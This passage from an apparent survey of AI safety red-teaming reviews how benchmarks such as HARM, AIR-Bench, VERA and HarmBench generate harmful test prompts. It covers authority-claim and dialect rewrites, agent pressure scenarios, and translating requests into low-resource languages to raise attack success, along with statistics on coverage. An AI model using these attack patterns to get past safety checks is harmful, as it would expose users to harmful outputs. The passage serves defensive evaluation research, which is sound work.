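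Even so, the prompts were uneven. The five most common regions made up 53.4% of region mentions, but with an even split among the 26 entries, any five would make up about 19%. Some of this may come from overlapping words, because "Europe" also matches "eastern Europe". Thirteen kinds of text appeared in only one prompt each, while "how-tos" made up 5%. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the model may have favoured some combinations. Unlike HARM's algorithm, the demonstration did not adjust later choices to make up for earlier ones. A team could, however, correct the mix and run it again.

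Zhang and colleagues use a detailed taxonomy to reach rare cases automatically, whereas Radharapu and colleagues expect automation to find the common problems so that human testers have more time for the rare ones.

### From laws and policies to prompts in AIR-Bench

HARM and AART both rely on a language model to suggest specific harms. For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues instead used a taxonomy that researchers had extracted by hand from government rules and company policies. It sorts 314 specific risks into 45 categories, which fall under 16 broader groups and then four top-level ones: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

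Since each risk comes from a document, a user can select the part of the benchmark that corresponds to a law or policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, maps to 23 of the 45 categories. A company can also test a model against its own published rules. But the documents change, and the researchers acknowledge that the taxonomy will need regular updates. OpenAI, for instance, removed its specific rules on military uses in January 2024.

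GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus drafted the first prompts for each risk. Experts revised the drafts, and the models used the revised versions as examples for the next batch. This continued until each risk had five to ten good prompts, most of which had gone through two or three rounds of human editing.

One of the risks is letting a model decide who qualifies for credit. The first draft asked the model to decide whether a client was eligible, based on a credit score and income. The revised prompt asks an AI assistant at a bank to decide on a $50,000 loan, and gives the applicant's credit score, salary and debts. The revision is closer to how the risk would appear in practice.

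GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with a claim that experts or authorities support the request. People also checked these versions. The finished benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk. If every original has both rewrites, there are 1,898 originals, or about six per risk. The rewrites help test whether phrasing changes a model's answer, but six is a better estimate of the number of separate situations per risk.

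A general definition of a harmful answer doesn't work equally well for loans, hate speech and medical advice, so the researchers also prepared separate grading instructions for each risk. They wrote the first ones by hand, GPT-4o produced the rest from these examples, and people edited about 30% of them. The grader gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for help with the request.

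The grades agreed closely with human judgements (kappa 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers contrast this with 0.69 for a benchmark that used one set of instructions for everything. The two figures come from different studies with different prompts, so separate instructions may account for only part of the difference.

AIR-Bench has fewer than a twentieth as many prompts as HARM, largely because people reviewed each one. Automation could remove that limit. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that its generated prompts for AIR-Bench's 314 risks are as diverse as human-curated sets.

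### Taxonomies for agents

To test an AI agent, testers need a prompt, something for the agent to work with, such as an inbox, files or a bank account, and a way to find out what it did. An agent can also cause damage while carrying out a reasonable request.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* around the ways an agent can go wrong. Its 16 types of failure include drifting from the original goal, trusting misleading information and exceeding the agent's authority. In one scenario, an agent helps to process building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but according to the records, it still needs a fire safety reinspection. A simulated user presses the agent to finish the job. Nothing in the user's request belongs to a usual category of harmful content, so tests generated from a list of forbidden subjects would be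 unlikely to include this one.

For each type of failure, experts wrote seven complete scenarios and GPT-5.4 wrote another 100. Claude Opus 4.7 helped score the new ones, and a program kept 60 of them while limiting how many came from similar fields or used similar tools. This gives 67 scenarios per type, or 1,072 in total. HARM keeps the numbers even by adjusting its choice of topics during writing, while this method generates extra scenarios and then keeps an equal number of each type.

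Two people checked 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, suitable tools and a correct label. They accepted 95.9%, but the standard was fairly lenient, since a scenario only had to be "acceptable" on all three. The sample was the first ten scenarios of each type in the order left by the filter, so the other scenarios could be worse if that order puts the best ones first. Mismatched labels were among the most common problems, so some scenarios are still in the wrong category after filtering.

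Jia and colleagues used the same categories for every agent. In *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), the lowest level of the taxonomy depends on the agent's tools. Given a broad risk such as leaking private data, a model lists the specific outcomes that these tools make possible. It then writes test cases for each outcome, with access to its earlier cases so that it can avoid repeating them.

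The researchers tried this on 16 agents, with four risks per agent, six outcomes per risk and five test cases per outcome, or 1,920 cases in total. They measured variety by counting the different sequences of tool calls that each group of 30 cases would require.

| Method | Different sequences per 30 cases |
|---|---|
| All cases written directly from the broad risk | 15.6 |
| Outcomes listed first, cases written independently | 18.3 |
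| Outcomes listed first, earlier cases shown | 28.4 |

Listing the outcomes, which makes the taxonomy finer, added about three sequences of actions, while showing the model its earlier cases added ten. But this measure understates the benefit of listing outcomes because it counts the agent's actions rather than its harms, and two cases can require the same sequence of actions but leak entirely different information.

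### Building the taxonomy from research papers

A taxonomy for agents can go out of date quickly because developers keep adding tools. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that automates both the taxonomy and the tests. VERA uses a language model to read research papers and maintain three taxonomies, which cover the resulting harm, the method of attack and the agent's environment.

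For each concept in a paper, the model can create a new entry, add evidence to an existing one, merge two entries that mean the same thing, or delete one that the evidence no longer supports. It then looks for branches with few entries and searches for more papers about them. HARM's algorithm similarly favours neglected descriptors, but VERA applies this step to the taxonomy itself. From about 800 papers, the system produced 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments.

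A new entry needs support from at least five papers or attack scenarios. This rule keeps out one-off terms and probably makes the taxonomy more stable. But it may also exclude harms that few researchers have studied, so the taxonomy can have the same gaps as the research.

The three taxonomies allow 286,440 combinations, many of them impossible or nearly identical. For each pair of risk and attack method, the program tried ten environments and discarded those without the necessary tools. After it removed duplicates, 39,078 possible goals remained, and the team turned 1,600 of them into working tests, an average of about 13 per risk. These tests can cover at most 17% of the 9,548 pairs of risk and method, but they do cover every pairing of the eight broad risk groups with the ten broad environment groups.

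Each test consists of a goal, a starting state and a program that checks the result. For a test about stolen passwords, the system might put an email containing a password in the agent's inbox. The checking program first examines what changed in the environment, then the record of the agent's actions. It relies on what the agent says only if the words themselves are the harm, because an agent can claim to have refused after doing the damage. This is stricter than asking a judge model to read a reply. However, the program runs only if the attacking model reports success, so the system would miss a harmful action that the attacking model did not detect.

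### Starting from tools instead of harms

All these systems begin with a list of harms, attacks or failures. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead begins with what the agent can do. A language model listed realistic sequences of tool calls, then identified where each could go wrong. For example, a search for a payee might return two people with the same name. The model wrote the user's request last. The users in these tests need not be malicious.

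The researchers extracted safety rules from existing benchmarks and added them to the agent's instructions to see whether the tests found anything new. They report that the rules left more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. Some of those failures are probably new problems, but this method would also count cases where the agent broke a rule that already covered the situation. Still, they found that working through the sequences first was more effective than asking a model for unsafe cases directly. That makes the agent's tools a useful second source of test cases, especially for harms that no taxonomy includes.

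*X-AgentRed* (2026) generates tests from a harm taxonomy, which merges categories from earlier agent benchmarks, and a network of 914 tools with 29,367 connections. To create a test, its program chooses a harm, finds a tool that could cause it, and moves backwards at random through the network to find steps that could lead to that tool. The program balances the number of tests across harms but sets no quotas for what triggers those harms.

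## What does taxonomy-first generation miss or distort?

A program that generates prompts from a taxonomy writes none about a harm the taxonomy omits, even if a team raises its output from ten prompts per entry to a thousand. That harm has zero weight in the overall attack success rate, so a model could fail on it every time without changing the score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy may not include every malicious intention, and they invite others to extend it. *BeaverTails* includes a similar warning about its 14 categories, so the problem isn't unique to top-down work. But when people write prompts first, a prompt that fits no category is still in the set, where someone can notice it, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they tagged many conversations "Other". In a top-down set, prompts for a missing category are never written, so reviewers can't discover the gap by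 reading them.

### How many benchmarks look for unforeseen harms

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they address. It uses the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Type of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
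|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks with established tests | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Risks understood in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) |

One of the two benchmarks in the last row used tests written by language models and revealed unexpected tendencies, such as telling users what they want to hear. The other tested several AI agents together and revealed behaviour such as herding.

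Only 72 of the 210 (34%) state which risks they leave out. Users of the others have to work out the gaps for themselves.

These counts are approximate, and the team describes them as "indicative trends". The 210 benchmarks are not a complete list, because the team searched conference papers and preprints by keyword and stopped when new benchmarks no longer revealed new patterns. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. They settled disagreements by discussion but did not report how often they disagreed. Coding errors are still unlikely to explain a difference as large as 170 to 2.

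This result follows partly from the definition of a benchmark. Someone who writes a fixed set of tests usually has a particular harm in mind, and once exploratory work finds a new harm, later benchmarks about it count as testing a known one. The coding doesn't compare top-down with bottom-up generation, since a collection of freely written insults and a set built from a taxonomy could both count as testing known risks. Still, the coding suggests that researchers seldom discover new harms by running benchmarks, so a team that wants to find them needs other methods as well.

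### The threat-model coverage gap

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the missing harms follow a pattern. The paper responds to recent studies in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than human red teamers, at lower cost, on benchmarks such as HarmBench. Some readers concluded that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad objects that these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, and can't show whether the list is complete.

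The argument has three steps:

1. A list of harms reflects the people who made it. At present that mostly means the English language, US and UK law, and Western institutions.
2. Tests built from the list rarely reveal harms that it leaves out.
3. An automated attacker working from the list can't tell that a category is missing, because noticing this usually takes familiarity with a place where that harm occurs.

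Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system, and compares this gap with failures in two older fields.

For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later found other kinds of attack, such as recovering a secret key from how long a calculation takes.

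In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

These cases involve two different gaps. Cryptographers had overlooked whole kinds of attack, which is like a taxonomy missing a category, and adding categories would fix it. The drug trials measured suitable outcomes but in too narrow a group of people, which is more like testing a listed harm in only one language. Fixing that requires running the same tests on a wider range of people. The oximeter case also partly reflects inaction, since researchers had documented the effect by 2005.

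The third step is too strong if it applies to all automation. A language model can suggest new categories when prompted, and VERA adds risks to its taxonomy as it processes research papers. But such systems can only learn from what people have written down.

Some of the supporting evidence is also hard to interpret. Gaikwad cites a study that found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English prompts. That comparison changes both language and conversation length, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to language.

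### A test in six languages

In a small experiment, Gaikwad also machine-translated 100 HarmBench requests from English into five other languages and sent all the versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

Gaikwad excluded the 25 copyright requests because they measured the model's ability rather than its safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Of the other 75 requests, 50 were standard and 25 were "contextual", meaning they came with background material.

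| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 (6.7%) |

The other five languages together had 35 unsafe replies out of 375. If language made no difference, the probability of such an uneven split would be 0.0013, according to a Fisher exact test.

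That test assumes that all 450 replies are independent, but they are replies to the same 75 requests in six languages. A request that succeeds in Hindi may well succeed in Swahili too, so the 375 replies contain less information than the number suggests. Kaur gives the standard correction for related prompts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group of related prompts, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. With five translations of each request and ρ at its maximum of 1, the 375 replies count as only 75. Comparing 7 unsafe replies out of 75 with none out of 75 raises the probability to about 0.007. Kaur cautions that using the corrected number in a test like this gives only an approximation.

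A more suitable test compares each request with its own translation. Eight requests drew safe replies in English but unsafe ones in Swahili, and none did the opposite. If language made no difference, each of those eight would be equally likely to draw the unsafe reply in either language, so the chance of all eight doing so in Swahili would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The figure is the same for Bengali, about 0.008 for Hindi and Yoruba, and about 0.03 for Tagalog. The original test therefore made the evidence look stronger than it is, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

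The cause of the difference is less certain. The classifier may be less accurate outside English. If it wrongly marked about one in eleven safe replies as unsafe in the other languages, and none in English, that would explain the whole result. Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment did not include a check on the classifier, and that no Yoruba speaker read the six Yoruba replies to contextual requests that the classifier marked unsafe. Translation errors seem less important, because keeping only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points.

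Gaikwad suggests treating the rates as a lower bound because English-centred safety tools do worse on prompts fully adapted to African languages. But classifier errors could have made the rates too high.

Even if every label is right, the experiment showed a language gap rather than a missing harm category. All 75 requests came from HarmBench, so the harms were already on an English-language list. A top-down team could find the same weakness by adding language as a dimension of its tests, much as AART's developers did with regions.

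To show that a category is missing, researchers would need a different experiment, such as asking local speakers to write prompts about harms they know and counting how many fit no existing category. Gaikwad proposes a related test of whether an automated attacker limited to an English-centred taxonomy finds local harms as often as local evaluators do, which could refute the argument. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that Gaikwad cites, comes closer to the first experiment because 155 African experts wrote the queries behind it. UbuntuGuard reports that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

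### Can incident reports fill the gap?

Developers don't have to foresee every harm if they can learn from incidents that users and journalists report after release, then add the new harms to their taxonomies and retrain their models. Gaikwad considers this the strongest counterargument and accepts that it works to some extent, citing a 2023 study that reported a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in languages with little training data. The new rates are far lower, but they come from a different model, so they are weak evidence that incident reports caused the decrease.

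Gaikwad replies that the reports are also skewed. Incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they over-represent harms from English-speaking countries and under-represent those that affect marginalised or remote groups. Updating a taxonomy more quickly won't help it cover incidents that never reach the database.

The reply is convincing about completeness, but a skewed source can still reveal new harms. Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud studied incidents and revealed failures that the mathematical tests had missed. Incident reports are also limited because they come after somebody has suffered the harm. Waiting for a report may be acceptable for bad financial advice, but not for help with a weapon that could kill many people.

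### How dividing a category changes the balance

A taxonomy can also skew testing among the harms it includes, because the way it divides them affects how many prompts each one gets. The published figures for HARM, Zhang and colleagues' system, illustrate this.

| Category | Prompts | Descriptors | Prompts per descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical but legal behaviour | 21,894 | 186 | 118 |
| Harm to oneself or others | 18,940 | 165 | 115 |
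| Privacy | 16,376 | 163 | 100 |
| Misinformation | 13,775 | 193 | 71 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 11,098 | 235 | 47 |
| Crime and illegality | 15,502 | 409 | 38 |
| High-stakes professional advice | 12,790 | 342 | 37 |
| Bias and fairness | 18,391 | 562 | 33 |

Bias and harm have almost the same number of prompts, but a harm descriptor has about 3.5 times as many prompts as a bias descriptor. If prompts were divided equally among all 2,255 descriptors, bias would have about 32,100 and harm about 9,400. Both distributions could be called balanced, but neither reflects how serious the harms are. Bias has the most descriptors largely because its list came from HolisticBias.

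The same thing happens within the harm category. Self-harm accounts for 89 of the category's 165 descriptors (54%) and about 10,000 of its 18,940 prompts (53%). If GPT-4 had listed twice as many ways to harm other people, the program would have written fewer prompts about self-harm for the same total number of prompts.

When every lowest-level entry gets the same number of prompts, splitting one entry in two doubles the number of prompts for that harm. Suppose a taxonomy has ten entries, and a model fails on 50% of prompts for one of them and 5% for each of the others. The overall attack success rate is 9.5%. If someone splits the entry with the 50% failure rate in two, that harm makes up 2/11 of the test instead of 1/10, and the same model's overall rate rises to about 13.2%.

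The effect on real scores may be smaller. Zhang and colleagues rated the safety of six models from 0 to 100 in each category. Alpaca, which had no safety training, scored 75.5 on bias but only 37.0 on crime. Its average is 55.8 when the categories are weighted by number of prompts and 58.8 when they are weighted by number of descriptors. Changing the weights barely affects the order of the six models. The weights would matter more for a model with a severe weakness in one category.

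### Overlapping and doubtful entries

A taxonomy can also split one risk into two entries by accident. HARM's self-harm list includes both "self-sabotage" and "engaging in self-sabotage", and both "recklessness" and "reckless behaviors", so each of these risks gets about twice as many prompts as it would with one entry. Other entries, such as "chronic indecision" and "impulsivity", are doubtful because it is hard to say what would count as a harmful reply. Almost any model may reply safely to prompts about these, which makes the category look safer without testing much.

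*BeaverTails* also acknowledges that some of its categories overlap significantly. *SafetyFlow* (2025), which used AI agents to build a benchmark of 23,446 prompts, reports overlaps in its machine-made taxonomy of 265 subcategories. Overlap makes labelling harder in any collection, but in a top-down set it also affects how many prompts the program writes.

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of machine-made taxonomies. Their system, built at Google, uses a language model to create three levels of topics. Experts largely agreed about the quality of the top two levels, but disagreed so much about the third that reviewing it by hand for every new test became impractical. The team therefore trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples.

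Four reviewers then rated taxonomies from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. The trained model's accuracy was 88%, compared with 60% for the untrained one. To get the top rating, a row had to be relevant, specific, varied and free of repetition at every level, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean an entry was wrong. The topics were education and culture, so the results could differ for harms. But HARM's descriptors, except those for bias, also came from a general-purpose model, and they are at the level where the experts disagreed most.

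The third level was still useful. Adding it raised the average failure rate of four models from 24.9% to 29.8% on medical advice, and from 13.8% to 16.5% on self-harm. The reported p-values (0.0027 and 0.0076) come from tests that pooled the four models' answers to the same queries, so they have the same independence problem as Gaikwad's.

### Prompts that don't match their labels

A top-down prompt keeps its assigned label even if the model that writes it strays from the subject, which can distort the results for a rare harm. Suppose 100 prompts carry a rare label, but 20 of them are really about a common harm that the tested model handles well. If that model fails on half of the other 80, the measured failure rate is 40% instead of 50%, and the team has 20 fewer tests of the rare harm than it thinks.

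Drift was usually much lower than this in the studies that checked for it. Reviewers of Rashid and colleagues' queries found that all the medical ones were relevant, while 2% of the self-harm ones were about mental health in general. AART's reviewers also found almost no drift from the assigned activity. But HARM's descriptors are narrower, so its prompts may drift more.

Some newer systems check labels as part of the process. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a language model grades each prompt against its assigned label as high quality, acceptable or poor, and rewrites the poor ones. A single model might repeat the writing model's mistakes, so *YouthSafe* (2025), a benchmark about risks to young people, used three different models as well as human reviewers. *YouthSafe* split its 1,572 generated conversations into 8,802 shorter excerpts, and the reviewers checked whether each showed the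 intended risk. This check is sensible because a conversation can match its label as a whole while its opening lines are harmless.

A more basic problem is that people don't always agree on the right label. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a human annotator labelled 100 conversations that already had reference labels and matched the full set of labels for only 45. The reference labels marked 52 of the conversations as harmless, so an annotator who labelled every conversation harmless would have matched 52, if the score counted those conversations. One annotator may not be typical, but the result suggests that a small measured drift could depend on who does the checking.

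A prompt can also involve several harms at once. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, recommends aiming each prompt at one risk, because counting a prompt under several categories could distort the scores. This makes results easier to interpret but leaves out combined harms, which are common. In *Safety Nudges*, 15 of the 48 conversations with harmful content had more than one label. The guide acknowledges that combined risks may create new harms, which its method doesn't cover.

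Prompts with the same label can also differ a lot. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as practical planning and fictional role play. A team could have plenty of prompts under that label but almost none about planning.

### Artificial phrasing

Generated prompts can be on topic and still sound unlike anything a user would write. In one of HARM's prompts, for the descriptor "backstabbing", a user asks how to go about backstabbing colleagues. People who plan to betray a colleague seldom describe it that way. Including the descriptor helps keep the prompt on topic, but it also makes the bad intention obvious, so the request is probably easier for a model to refuse.

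Rashid and colleagues compared their queries with human-written ones and with generic synthetic ones, which a language model wrote without a taxonomy. The table gives the average failure rate across four models.

| Source of queries | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| NodeSyn, all three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The generic queries were less subtle than the others. The instructions for medical advice required a single short prompt to demand a diagnosis or treatment, add urgency and try to get around the safety rules. This probably made the prompts easy to recognise. NodeSyn also used a taxonomy to generate its queries, so working from categories doesn't have to produce crude prompts. Before writing the queries, the system searched for published research on each topic and noted which groups of people the topic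 affected.

A higher failure rate doesn't prove that the queries are more realistic. The researchers did not compare them with a sample of real chatbot queries. Their human-written self-harm queries came from a dataset made to detect suicidal posts in online forums, so those may not have been typical chatbot requests either.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. We would expect some difference, since most users aren't trying to cause harm. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead, so we can't tell whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers write.

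An even spread of prompts doesn't resemble real use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated and real questions for a system that searches documents. The generated questions covered the whole collection, while real users wrote short questions about a few urgent matters, such as exam deadlines. A system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. Red teams often choose an even spread to reach harms that few users ask about. But the average score on such a set doesn't estimate how often users will encounter harm, so Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by prevalence.

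## How many tests does a rare category need, and can missing categories be estimated?

In the invented collection of 1,000 prompts, the smallest category had four. If a model fails on all four instead of none, its overall attack success rate rises by 4/1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. That rise is easy to miss because, if the true overall rate is about 5%, the rate measured on a random set of 1,000 prompts typically differs from it by about 0.7 points by chance.

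Reporting each category separately solves this problem, but four prompts can't tell us much about a category.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model replies harmfully to a share f of all the prompts that people could write about some harm. If a tester picks n of those prompts at random, the chance that the model passes every test is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, we find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

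(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a higher failure rate than this would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

| Prompts with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a 5% failure rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | almost zero |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. Drug regulators rely on this "rule of 3" when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age group, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. A harm category is like a subgroup, so finding no failures in 1,000 prompts gives little reassurance about a category that has four of those prompts.

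A class-balanced set with ten prompts per category, like SORRY-Bench, can therefore detect only frequent failures within a single category. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts in each of 50 categories. About 30 categories would show no failures in such a test, and 20 would show at least one. A reader might conclude that the model is safe in 30 categories and weak in 20, even though its failure rate is the same in all 50.

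The 95% confidence also applies to one category at a time. To be 95% confident that all 50 bounds hold at once, a cautious team would divide the 5% risk of error by 50. The bound for ten clean prompts then rises from 26% to 50%.

When a category does have failures, standard confidence intervals can mislead. With one failure in ten prompts, the standard 95% interval is −9% to 29%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, an alternative, is 2% to 40%. In the simulations of small test sets in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as their confidence level implies, but standard intervals did not.

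Under Kaur's stricter requirement, a clean result should help distinguish a model with a 1% failure rate from one with a 0.5% rate. After 138 clean prompts, the result is twice as likely to have come from the safer model, and after 458 it is ten times as likely. AdvBench's 520 prompts meet this standard only if all its harms count as one category. Giving 50 categories 299 prompts each would take 14,950 prompts.

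Better attacks can reduce the number of tests needed. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then provides as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attack succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, a failed attack would provide no evidence.

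### Why similar prompts count for less

The formula assumes that each prompt is a separate random draw. Near-duplicates break this assumption, as Gaikwad's translated requests did, so they need the same correction.

Suppose a category has ten prompts, made up of two scenarios with five rewordings each, and results within a scenario are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.8). The ten prompts then provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 26% to about 72%. For AIR-Bench's 18 or so prompts per risk, the bound would be 15% if the prompts were independent, but 39% if the rewrites added no information to the six or so originals.

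AdvBench has a similar problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. AdvBench's 520 prompts therefore provide less evidence than Kaur's calculation assumes.

Researchers can estimate ρ from test results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has an average of about 45 questions generated from each rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.896, so the benchmark's thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

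This correction doesn't always change a conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging related prompts before testing the main result only reduced the measured gap from 0.82 to 0.80. However, the benchmark had over a thousand separate groups of prompts. A rare category may have only two or three, and then the correction matters much more.

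### How easily a random collection misses a category

Bottom-up collections can also miss a category entirely. If a category makes up a share p of what the writers produce, the chance that N random prompts include none from it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

A category with a 0.1% share of test cases has a 37% chance of being missing from a collection of 1,000. If there were 50 such categories, about 18 would typically be missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones.

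A team would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from such a category, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of including at least ten. A top-down team that has the category on its list can write ten prompts for it directly.

### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects and want to estimate how many species they haven't caught. They base the estimate on the rarest species in the sample, because a sample with many species caught only once has probably missed others. For test sets, harm categories take the place of species.

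The Good-Turing estimator comes from the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next prompt will belong to a category not yet seen:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / N

where f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one prompt. To see why this works, remove one prompt from the collection and check whether its category still appears among the others. It will be missing only if that prompt was the category's single example. This happens for f₁ of the N prompts, so f₁/N estimates how often one more prompt would open a new category.

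Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of categories:

total categories ≥ seen categories + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of categories with exactly two prompts. If a category's expected number of prompts is λ, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all categories gives the expected values of f₀ (the number missing), f₁ and f₂. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then shows that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal when all the categories are equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true number missing is higher.

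Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts in 40 categories, with eight categories seen once and four seen twice. Good-Turing gives 8/1,000, or 0.8%, as the estimated share of prompts that belong to unseen categories. Chao1 gives 40 + 64/8 = 48 categories, so at least eight are probably missing. We would expect these counts if about 22 categories each had a 0.1% share, because on average eight of them would be missing, eight would appear once and four would appear twice.

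Both estimates are rough. The standard error of the Good-Turing figure is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N, or 0.4 percentage points, so the true unseen share could be from almost zero to about 1.6%. A few labels can shift the Chao1 estimate noticeably. It would be 56 if two categories had been seen twice instead of four, and 44 if eight had.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to software testing and treats it as an upper bound because it overestimates the unseen share on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, while the true unseen share averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples, so a single estimate can easily be too low.

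A related method, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new categories would appear if the team collected t times as many prompts again:

new categories ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the estimator performs well for t up to 1, where the collection doubles, but can become unstable beyond that. In the example, the first two terms are 8 and −4 when t is 1. When t is 10, they are 80 and −400, and each category seen three times adds another 1,000.

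### Why purposeful writing breaks the estimates

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that every prompt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. People who write test cases usually break this assumption, because they choose each prompt with the others in mind.

In a class-balanced set with ten prompts per category, for example, f₁ is zero, so the estimated unseen share is zero regardless of how many harms the taxonomy leaves out. Editing can cause the opposite error: if a team deletes similar prompts until each category has one, f₁ equals N and the estimated unseen share is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly warn against using a curated list with a single entry per bug.

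Open-ended human collections come closer to independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the prolific workers in the Anthropic study wrote hundreds of attacks each, sometimes from one template, so their prompts weren't independent. Changing the instructions partway through would also change the distribution. Labeling also affects the estimate, since dividing categories more finely creates more categories with only one prompt, and each sorting error can falsely add another.

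Even a valid estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample. If crowdworkers' prompts give an unseen share of 0.8%, the next prompt from the same kind of worker, with the same instructions, has a 0.8% chance of revealing a new category, but the chance for a real user's prompt could be different.

Sampling from a language model with fixed instructions fits the assumption better. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues generated without examples would qualify, though the estimate would apply to the kinds of questions Gopher tends to generate. Their reinforcement learning runs would not fit the assumption because training kept changing the distribution.

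Researchers have used such estimators on other kinds of model output. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked several models to suggest applications for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most distinct ideas, but a small Mistral model had the highest estimated total, counting ideas it had not yet produced. The number of categories found so far may therefore be a poor guide to which prompt generator has more left to find.

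### Unseen failures in coding agents

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to failures instead of prompts. They ask how likely the next test is to reveal a kind of failure that no earlier test revealed.

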